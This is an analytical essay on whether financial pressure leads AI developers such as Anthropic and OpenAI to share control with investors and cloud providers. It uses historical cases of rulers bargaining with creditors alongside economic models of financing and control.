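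Comparing Poland with Romania gives premise 1 some support, but the countries differed in more than debt. Poland's indebted government negotiated in 1989, while Romania's debt-free government, facing the same Soviet leader, did not. However, Ceaușescu had also left almost nobody to negotiate with. Linz and Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, rate the independence of civil society as medium to high under ordinary authoritarian rule but only low to medium under what they call sultanistic rule, a highly personal and arbitrary kind of dictatorship. Romania was much closer to the sultanistic type. Czechoslovakia is also a problem for the premise, because its communist government owed the West relatively little and still negotiated a handover within weeks of the mass protests of November 1989.

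### Who gets the concessions

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modelled a government that wants revenue from citizens whose assets it could tax. The government may defer to those citizens on policy so that they pay more willingly. Bates and Lien argued that the more easily citizens can move their assets away, the more they gain from this bargain.

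Suppose a king taxes wealth at 30 percent. His landowners have land worth 100, and his merchants have ships and coin worth 100. Both groups want him to drop a planned war. The land stays where it is whatever he does, so it brings in 30 either way. If he goes to war, the merchants will move 80 of their wealth abroad, leaving 20 to tax. If he gives up the war, they will move only 20, leaving 80. The revenue he gains by conceding is

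$$\Delta R = t\,(K_{\text{concede}} - K_{\text{refuse}})$$

where *t* is the tax rate and *K* is the taxable wealth that remains in each case. For the merchants this is 0.3 × (80 − 20), or 18. For the landowners it is zero. If the war is worth 15 to the king, he will drop it to please the merchants, but he would have ignored the landowners had they been the only ones to object.

On this reasoning, a developer should concede most to investors who have not yet committed their money, because they can still take it elsewhere. A cloud company that has already built a data centre for one developer has less bargaining power, because the data centre, like land, can't easily be moved.

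The historical record is mixed on whether mobile assets give their owners leverage over rulers. North and Weingast describe Parliament as representing wealth holders, but many of its members were landowners, whose main asset could not move. They had leverage because the Crown needed their consent to tax them. Prichard (2015) cites the political scientist Scott Gehlbach's work on post-Soviet states, which tended to favour large, immobile firms because these were easy to tax. Silve, in *Democratic spillovers*, accepts that democratization followed where representative bodies acted for the owners of the more mobile asset. But Silve argues that big property owners in Latin America used informal ties with governments to win favours for themselves without opening up power to others, and that this reinforced autocracy.

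Wright's findings are harder to reconcile with Bates and Lien's argument. He studied up to 122 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2002 and asked whether economic crises led to democratization. He used three measures of how attractive it was to leave each country: its trade links as predicted from geography, its neighbours' income per person and its past migration. Where leaving was more attractive, people who could have protested emigrated instead, and crises were less likely to bring democracy.

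The two ideas are compatible because the effect of leaving depends on what the ruler loses. A king loses revenue when his richest taxpayers leave, so he has a reason to bargain, but a dictator may be glad when his angriest citizens emigrate. An AI firm could similarly be content if its most worried investors sold their shares to people who worried less.

### Protest, war and lost patrons

None of the four governments gave up power as soon as money ran short. The Stuarts extorted loans, Poland's generals imposed martial law, Botha extended his emergency powers and Ceaușescu rationed food. In the three countries that reached a settlement, coercion later stopped working or became too expensive, and money was only part of the reason.

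Mass protest is the most general rival explanation for why these rulers gave up power. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016) reports that mass mobilisation was an important factor in more than half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008. It also notes that dictatorships that had played the great powers off against each other lost support when the Cold War ended. Protest and the loss of foreign support could together account for most of what happened in Poland. In England, war caused much of the change, first through William's invasion and then through his need for money to fight France.

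These explanations overlap with premise 1 more than they compete with it. Strikers withhold something a government needs, and so does a patron who stops sending aid or troops. If "resources" includes labour and military protection, all three settlements support the premise. But this broad reading makes the comparison with AI firms less useful, because Anthropic's cloud providers are not going on strike and it doesn't need troops.

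Studies of many countries have found only modest evidence that economic trouble is linked to the fall of dictators. Wright cites earlier research that found such a link, but also some large exceptions. Robert Mugabe's regime in Zimbabwe became more authoritarian during a crisis that began in 1999, and Gnassingbé Eyadéma ruled Togo for 38 years through several severe contractions. Pavlova, in a dissertation on financial crises in autocracies, found that the effect depends on the type of crisis and the regime's institutions, and that some policy responses prolong authoritarian rule. Rulers who live on oil income are a special case, and researchers disagree about them.

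This research is also about recessions and financial crises, which hurt a ruler's friends and enemies alike. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a lender cuts off one ruler to win something from him. The evidence on that is still mainly a handful of histories, and people tend to pick histories in which something dramatic happened. An article about the origins of constitutional government is less likely to mention a king who ran short of money, robbed his lenders and stayed in power until he died.

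The weak form of premise 1 is therefore true, because at least one ruler accepted lasting limits on his power partly to get money. These cases give little support to the stronger claim that financial need alone regularly produces such concessions.

### Promises made under strain

A ruler who concedes something because he needs money has less reason to honour the concession once he has the money. Economists call this a commitment problem. Suppose that breaking a promise to his lenders would save the ruler *G* today, and that keeping their trust is worth *b* to him in every later year. Suppose also that he values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before. Then he keeps his promise only if

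$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,b \;\ge\; G$$

Suppose *G* is 100 and *b* is 10. If *δ* is 0.95, the lenders' trust is worth 190 to the ruler, so he pays. If a war puts his throne at risk, he will care less about the distant future. If *δ* falls to 0.8 as a result, their trust is worth only 40 and he defaults. North and Weingast note that rulers have a long history of breaking agreements under the financial strain of major wars.

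A new source of money can have the same effect. If other lenders appear, the trust of the old ones might be worth only 3 a year. Even the patient ruler then defaults, because keeping that trust is worth 57 and defaulting is worth 100. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of his Jewish subjects in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a religious order that also acted as bankers, in similar circumstances. Their usefulness as lenders had protected both groups only while the king had no better source of loans.

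Institutions can make a ruler's promise to repay harder to break. After 1688, the king could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament's agreement. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, managed the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the king would have lost his main source of new credit. Later kings also had reason to keep their promises because Charles I had been executed and James II had been deposed.

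North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing, meaning that each side has an incentive to keep to it afterwards. In England, one of the Crown's incentives was its continuing need for money, since wars with France recurred for more than a century. The English case is therefore much better evidence that a ruler who needs money will accept limits than that those limits would last if he became rich.

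South Africa's negotiators faced the opposite difficulty, because the government was about to lose power to the people it was making a deal with. Whites needed some assurance that an elected majority would not rewrite the agreement. The parties settled on 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect, and a new Constitutional Court would check that it did. In 1996 the court sent the first draft back, and it approved a revised text three months later.

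The Polish communists had a weaker guarantee. Their reserved majority in the lower house depended on two small allied parties. Solidarity won every seat it was allowed to contest there and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. The allied parties then changed sides, and Poland had a non-communist prime minister by August, less than five months after the Round Table ended.

Written rules work best when a breach is obvious and somebody is ready to react. Haggard and Kaufman give presidential term limits as an example. In a survey of elections in semi-authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2006, sitting rulers held on to power in 93 percent of the contests they entered, while their chosen successors won only 52 percent. A term limit is simple, and a ruler who ignores it does so in full view of his opponents and his rivals inside the party. An AI developer would find it much easier to evade a promise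 to "consult" its investors before releasing a model than a rule that a named person must sign off on the release.

### How a company differs from a king

A company's lenders can ask for collateral and, unlike a king's lenders, go to court. They therefore have much less need for anything like Parliament's veto, which removes the motive that North and Weingast treat as central to the English settlement. That motive might survive for someone who wants a developer to keep a promise about safety, because such promises are often vague, a breach is hard to price, and an outsider may have no right to sue.

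A company can also go bankrupt, and its creditors may then take it over or sell its assets, including its models. No foreign bank ever had that much power over South Africa. But creditors get this power only after the company has failed, and they would normally use it to recover their money. The highest bidder for the models could well be another frontier developer.

Kings could seldom sell the realm to a richer neighbour, but the owners of a struggling AI company can sell it long before that point. They may prefer a sale to a pact because the buyer pays them for the control they give up. Outsiders who had hoped for a share of control would then have to start again with a stronger company.

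England's government learned to borrow from many investors at once, and they took up the whole of the Bank of England's first loan in under two weeks, but the Crown had first conceded control of taxes to Parliament. Anthropic, by contrast, could sell shares to the public without giving its new shareholders control of its budget, because company law and the courts already gave them some protection. A shareholder who dislikes how Anthropic builds its models can sell in seconds. Selling is much easier than emigrating to escape a ruler, but it puts about as little pressure on those in charge.

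A developer that runs short of money may negotiate sooner than the Stuarts did, because it cannot use force. Charles I jailed people who refused to lend to him, and Poland's generals could use the army, but a developer cannot imprison its bankers or seize a chipmaker's stock. It has to find another supplier, spend less, sell itself or make concessions.

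## Investors: money with few votes attached

Start-ups that run short of cash routinely give investors some control. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised more money than any start-up before them, yet their investors have less say than investors in an ordinary software company.

### When a founder hands over control

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained why money and control tend to go together in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In their model, a founder with an idea but no money gets funding from an investor who cares only about making more money. The founder also cares about things the investor can't share in, such as staying in charge or seeing the idea through. These aims will eventually conflict. The two can't foresee every decision they will disagree about well enough to settle it in a contract, but they can agree in advance who will decide.

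Suppose a project is equally likely to go well or badly, and somebody must then choose between carrying on and selling the company. All the money goes to the investor.

| How the project goes | Choice | Money | Value to the founder of staying in charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Carry on | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Well | Sell | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Badly | Carry on | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Badly | Sell | 70 | 0 | 70 |

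Continuing the project is better overall if it goes well, and selling the company is better if it goes badly. If the investor always decides, they will sell even a successful company, because the sale brings in 10 more. The founder loses 40 and would pay the investor not to sell, but has nothing to pay with.

If the founder always decides, the investor has to pay the founder to agree to sell the failing company. The sale brings in an extra 60 but leaves the founder 40 worse off. If they split the net gain of 20 equally, the investor pays the founder 50 and keeps 20 of the 70 from the sale. The investor then gets 100 in the good case and 20 in the bad one, an average of 60.

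An investor who had to put in 80 would refuse those terms. They would accept if they could take over when the project went badly, because they would then receive either 100 or 70, an average of 85. The founder would keep control if the project went well. If the project cost only 50, the founder could keep control in both cases, but if it cost 88, the investor would insist on control in both. So the founder gives up only as much control as it takes to get the money. Aghion and Bolton compare founder control to selling non-voting shares, and control that passes to the investor after bad results to borrowing.

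Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg compared such theories with real contracts in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), which examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts divided profits, votes and board seats separately, so an investor's share of one could differ from its share of another. On average, the venture capitalists held nearly half the claims on profits. They controlled the board in a quarter of cases and the founders did in 14 percent, while in the rest neither side had a majority. Control often depended on results, much as in Aghion and Bolton's model. The venture capitalists took over if the company did badly, and if it did very well they gave up most of their control but kept their claim on profits.

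This pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes investors will restrain AI. A developer with extremely capable models is likely to be doing well financially, and a standard contract leaves the founder in charge in that case. An investor who takes over a failing developer will probably sell it or replace its chief executive to get some money back.

### Why AI developers gave up less

Anthropic's early investors did get some say in its governance. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) analyzed the charter in force before the company went public. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier version of the charter, certain decisions, which Anthropic did not publish, needed the approval of either that director or 61 percent of the board. This was much less than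 a veto, because five directors could go ahead without her.

One explanation for why investors got few votes is that they wanted the shares very badly. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, selling less than 7 percent of the company. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, the expected returns were so large compared with the money needed that the founders could stay in charge whatever happened. Competition also made it risky for any one investor to ask for a veto over new models.

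Amazon and Google had their own reasons to invest without voting rights. They already profited from Anthropic as its suppliers. Britain's competition authority also examined both investments in 2024 to decide whether either amounted to a merger. It cleared both, but board seats or voting shares would have made clearance harder to get.

Founders outside AI have also become better at keeping votes. Companies that list with more than one class of share usually do so to let founders outvote the public. They made up 41 percent of American listings in 2025, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Large investors have fought the practice for years, but they have had little financial reason to boycott it, because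 technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4.

If founders kept control because money was plentiful, investors could demand more control when it becomes scarce. Scarcity will make less difference if the biggest investors avoid votes for legal and commercial reasons.

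### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, up to 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
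| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

Shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Selling more Class A shares doesn't change this, because the single Class F share keeps 50.1 percent of the votes however many Class A shares there are. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but this would not reduce the founders' votes either.

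The founders lose control of their share of the vote in two cases. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A holders, so the public would decide. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even then, outside shareholders could not quickly take over. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The trust would still elect a majority of the board.

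The founders can't simply overrule the trust either, because their vote fills three of the seven board seats and the trust fills four. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that under the prospectus the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily operations. If they wanted to stop a model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

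Employees could deny the trust a board majority, because one of its four seats comes with an extra condition. When the trust chooses a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. If the employees sided against the trust, it would have only three directors of its own choosing, one short of a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

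The trust's appointees were also short of a majority when Anthropic filed to go public. One of the board seats the trust fills was vacant, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could break a tie under the charter at the time, as loops notes.

It is still unclear who can stop the release of a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit rule giving the board the last word. A separate company policy is more specific. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the chief executive and another Anthropic official judge whether the risk assessment and the release plans are adequate. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers already pose much the same risk, the board and the trust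 must both approve it. This gives the board and the trust, rather than the investors, something close to a veto over the decisions that matter most.

Outside shareholders can't easily make the trust do its job either. Sharma reports that to enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price, that much Class A stock would cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google each own more than 10 percent of the company, but their shares carry no votes.

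Investors once had a more drastic option, as Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could terminate the trust arrangement. The founders now hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so outside shareholders can't form even a simple majority without them. This is a small loss for people who want shared control, because the power would have let investors remove a check on the company without replacing it.

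### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November and offered 980 million of them, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks handling the sale also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, so Anthropic reported a larger figure when the sale closed two days later. It also reported a private sale of Class N shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026).

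| | Shares (millions) | Amount ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering at pricing | 980.0 | 81.3 |
| Banks' option | 147.0 | 12.2 |
| Public offering at closing | 1,127.0 | 93.5 |
| Private sale of Class N shares | 313.3 | 26.0 |
| Total | 1,440.3 | 119.5 |
| Less shares sold by existing holders | 23.6 | 2.0 |
| Received by Anthropic before fees | 1,416.6 | 117.6 |

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, but suppliers had already agreed to provide some of this. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD, a chipmaker, had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in the listing counts towards that. Excluding these two purchases, the listing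 raised about $105 billion before fees.

By paying early, Google and AMD also gave up the leverage that came with attaching conditions to the money.

The other private buyers were Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC, so several of the most powerful firms in the supply chain became shareholders on the same day. All seven paid $83 a share for stock without votes, the same price the public paid for stock with votes. If they had valued a formal say in the company, they would probably have wanted a discount or a different class of share. This is only weak evidence that they didn't value one, because Class A votes can hardly ever change an outcome while the founders stay united. Class N shares also become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so such a buyer would get voting rights that Amazon doesn't have while it holds the shares.

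Public investors had even less opportunity to negotiate. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that demand was strong and that up to 20 percent of the shares were allocated to individual investors. A large pension fund could in principle organise other investors to hold out for better terms, but the shares closed above the offer price on their second day of trading, so Anthropic evidently had enough buyers without them.

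The listing also reduced Anthropic's need to raise more money. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner, and the new money exceeds that by more than $40 billion. An investor who wanted a say in return for funding would have had a better chance of getting it in May.

### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's investors had no vote either when its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and its members' duty was to the non-profit's mission. OpenAI had warned investors in its commercial arm to view their money in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal minutes before it was announced.

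The board explained only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft and other investors began pressing for his return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If that deal collapsed, many employees would lose the chance to sell valuable shares. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

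Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that the causes remain contested. An independent review later attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns.

The employees passed all four tests of leverage. OpenAI could not operate without them or replace them in time, they could afford to leave because Microsoft would pay them, and nearly all of them made the same threat. Investors were in a weaker position on their own. Those who had already invested could not withdraw their money, and lawyers saw little basis for a lawsuit. But investors could make the employees' threat more believable. Microsoft offered the employees jobs, and Thrive's offer gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. It is hard to tell whether the board would have given in to either group alone.

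This is good evidence for premise 3, that outsiders can credibly withhold what a developer needs. People without a vote reversed a decision that the board was legally entitled to make. It is poor evidence for premises 4 and 5. The investors wanted the old management back rather than a say over models, and they succeeded by defeating the board, which was supposed to restrain the company on the public's behalf. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer's seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024 as competition regulators looked into its relationship with OpenAI.

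### Funding with conditions

Over the next two years, OpenAI's investors made a more deliberate demand, that the company restructure. Until 2025, its structure capped the profit they could receive and sent anything above the cap to the non-profit. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but warned that it might invest as little as $20 billion itself if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

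OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and investors received ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. Bargaining theory would predict this result, because SoftBank had not yet paid most of the money, OpenAI needed it soon, and few others could invest as much.

Investors can change the corporate structure of a frontier developer, which is more than suppliers of chips or electricity have publicly achieved, but they used that power to obtain more profit. OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the non-profit's control of the business, and two state attorneys general, not investors, helped to prevent that. Stokel-Walker reports that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the equity and can appoint and remove every director of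 the commercial company.

The investors' condition did not strictly require the end of non-profit control, since SoftBank accepted the compromise. But the episode is a warning for anyone who wants outsiders to have a say over AI, because a developer's need for capital created pressure to weaken an outside check, and another outsider had to push back.

### A smaller round in 2026

If plentiful money explains why founders kept control, OpenAI's fundraising in late 2026 should have given investors a chance to gain some. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI stocks, and that OpenAI lowered its target from $30 billion to about $20 billion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion.

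Reluctant investors wanted a lower price, as one would expect from people who think a company is worth less than it claims. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, reports that OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking as well as the amount. If OpenAI raised $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, including the new money, investors would get 2 percent of the company. At $800 billion, they would get 2.5 percent. A veto over new models would not correct an inflated price, and it could reduce the investment's value by delaying products.

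Aghion and Bolton's model gives another reason why a shortfall of $9 billion is a weak test of what OpenAI would concede in a real emergency. In the example above, the investor insisted on control only because receiving all the money was still not enough. OpenAI is far from that point. It can offer a lower price, a larger share of the company or a promise to repay new investors first, and founders who value control will try all of these before giving any of it up.

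Investors' private contracts may give them more rights than the press has reported. Investors in private companies often get the right to block a sale of the company or the creation of shares that rank above theirs. These rights protect the value of an investment, and would only incidentally give investors influence over decisions about training or releasing models.

The fall in AI stocks made many rival investors hold back at once, which they could not easily have arranged among themselves. The foreign banks that stopped lending to South Africa in 1985 had a similar effect without a common political demand. But investors who withdraw together for financial reasons will usually return once investing looks profitable again.

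Investors' reluctance could even reduce outside control. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune that the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

### Sovereign wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund invests on behalf of a state, so it may well want something besides profit. MGX, which Abu Dhabi created in 2024 to invest in AI, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has also invested in Anthropic.

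In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told employees that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. He worried that the hope of further funding would give those states soft power, and that they might want other things in return, such as large data centres on their territory. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such demands, and to refuse any that investors made.

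Amodei's message is some of the best evidence for premise 4, because it shows a developer expecting investors to ask for more than money. It also suggests that their leverage would come from money they had not yet invested. Anthropic's listing weakened this kind of influence by letting it sell shares to many other people.

A data centre in Abu Dhabi would give the host state income, jobs and perhaps access to advanced chips, but no say over how Anthropic trains its models. OpenAI announced a large data centre project there in May 2025, though MGX's investment in OpenAI may not have been the reason.

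American law discourages these funds from asking for control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign stake in a sensitive technology company if the stake comes with a board seat, an observer's seat, access to technical secrets or a role in important decisions. A purely financial stake is much less likely to draw scrutiny. A state that wanted a veto over an American developer would therefore have to persuade the American government as well as the developer.

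Developers can also refuse investment from particular states. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its non-voting stake in Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, and a fund from Abu Dhabi bought the largest block. Anthropic could reject buyers even for shares that somebody else was selling, so a fund could hardly expect it to accept political conditions on new shares.

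### Returns, disclosure and corporate form

Investors have been most successful at winning financial terms. OpenAI's investors got the limit on their profits removed, and Anthropic's got shares that they can sell on a public market. OpenAI's change of corporate form will probably last, so it meets part of the definition of shared control. But it changed who receives the profits without giving investors any right to make or block decisions about AI.

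Investors have also obtained information. On 7 October 2026, loops complained that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was secret. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed it with the prospectus, as American law requires of a company selling shares to the public. Anyone can now read the rules for choosing trustees and directors. Investors can also sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about what it promises on safety. But a court would normally compensate them for their losses rather than stop a model's release.

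Delaware law also lets holders of at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. At $83 a share, that takes about 24,100 shares, which a charity or a wealthy individual could easily buy. Such a suit would be hard to win, because directors meet the standard if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that every person of sound judgment would reject. Shareholders therefore have little power to make directors put safety ahead of profit, though the law gives directors room to do so.

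The board seat that Anthropic's preferred investors filled before the company went public came closest to shared control. It gave them one vote in seven on any matter that reached the board. The investors lost their separate right to fill that seat when Anthropic went public, and the founders' share now carries a majority of the vote for it. The venture capitalists that Kaplan and Strömberg studied gave up similar rights when their companies succeeded.

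## Cloud providers: long contracts that bind both sides

Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have more leverage over Anthropic as cloud providers than as holders of its non-voting shares. An investor hands over money once, while a cloud provider delivers computing power every day and could in theory stop. But their contracts with Anthropic run for roughly seven to ten years, and neither side can easily get out of them.

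### How a compute contract works

A small business can rent a few chips by the hour. A frontier developer needs so many that it has to reserve them, often before the provider has finished the data centre. The provider promises to deliver a certain amount of capacity by certain dates, and the developer promises to spend a minimum sum over the life of the contract. If it uses less, it pays the difference anyway, so its total payment is

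$$\text{payment} = \max(M,\; p \times q)$$

where *M* is the minimum, *p* is the price of a unit of computing and *q* is the number of units the developer uses.

Suppose a developer has agreed to pay a cloud provider at least 100, however much computing it uses. After it has used 60 worth, another provider offers to do the remaining work for 25 instead of 40. Switching would raise the developer's total bill from 100 to 125, because it would still owe the first provider the full 100. A developer with this kind of take-or-pay commitment therefore can't credibly threaten to leave until the contract is nearly over.

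Developers accept these terms partly because committed capacity is much cheaper. Google advertised discounts of about 56 percent to customers who committed to using some of its AI chips for three years, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator.

The provider also gives up the threat of withholding chips. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel its contract with Amazon only if Amazon materially breaches it and fails to fix the breach. If Amazon withheld chips to win a say over new models, Anthropic could probably cancel, and Amazon would lose whatever remained of the contract's $110 billion or more.

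Moving to another cloud takes work even when no contract prevents it. A developer has to adapt its systems and copy huge amounts of data, which the old provider may charge for. If the new provider uses different chips, engineers must also rewrite the software that controls the chips directly. Nvidia's CUDA software and Amazon's equivalent each work only with their own company's chips.

The FTC gives the example of OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which the companies announced in July 2019. OpenAI was still labelling changes to its public code "move to azure" 17 months later, in December 2020. That label is weak evidence of how long the whole move took, but even a six-month move would do little to help a developer whose provider had just cut it off.

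### Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed a lot of computing power but did not want to become a product company to pay for it. Instead, it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

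Microsoft gained a large customer and early access to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI gained a supercomputer. But Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. Microsoft may have seen little risk in this term, because AGI seemed remote in 2019.

By 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI's technology far more valuable, and OpenAI needed far more money to run it. Microsoft remained its exclusive cloud provider and gained stronger terms on AGI. Willison cites a press report that the two companies secretly agreed to count AGI as reached only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's rights by announcing a scientific milestone.

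Microsoft also had the right to keep using OpenAI's technology if OpenAI collapsed. During the dispute over Altman's dismissal that November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Few suppliers have such a good fallback if they lose a customer.

OpenAI then needed more computing capacity than Microsoft was willing or able to build. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which let it offer new capacity before OpenAI could buy from anyone else. OpenAI gained more suppliers, and Microsoft no longer had to build everything OpenAI asked for.

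Later that year OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for its corporate restructuring, on which part of SoftBank's investment depended. Microsoft (2025) announced its support and new terms in October. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would now cover models developed after AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim.

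OpenAI got its restructuring and an end to the right of first refusal. It also got permission to sell some products through other clouds and to release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The permission to release models implies that an earlier contract had restricted such releases, so a cloud provider probably had some say over how a frontier developer released its models. Microsoft's motive was presumably commercial, since free models compete with the ones it had the exclusive right to sell.

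The same agreement also limited Microsoft. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to thresholds on computing power, set well above what leading models then used. This is evidence that companies can write limits on training into a commercial contract. But here the developer imposed the limit on its supplier, probably to protect its own lead.

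Amazon then offered OpenAI an alternative in which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company.

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud and will usually get new products first. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

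Willison and Directions on Microsoft both infer from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI gained the freedom to make cloud providers compete for its business, and Microsoft gained an income that a declaration of AGI could not end early. The expert panel, the only outside body with a known role in these contracts, apparently lost most of its purpose after six months. This is evidence against premise 5, that what outsiders win would last. The panel had no power to resist because the two companies had created it by contract and could remove it the same way.

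### What the FTC found

The FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published the results in January 2025, with many details blacked out and most companies unnamed.

At least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that providers had used these rights to varying degrees. The study's discussion of control is mainly about boards. Besides Microsoft's observer seat, it mentions that the investor Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

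Rights over sales were more specific. In at least one case, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. This restricted when the developer could release a model, but such a right is unlikely to slow AI down, because the provider wanted to get the model as soon as anyone else.

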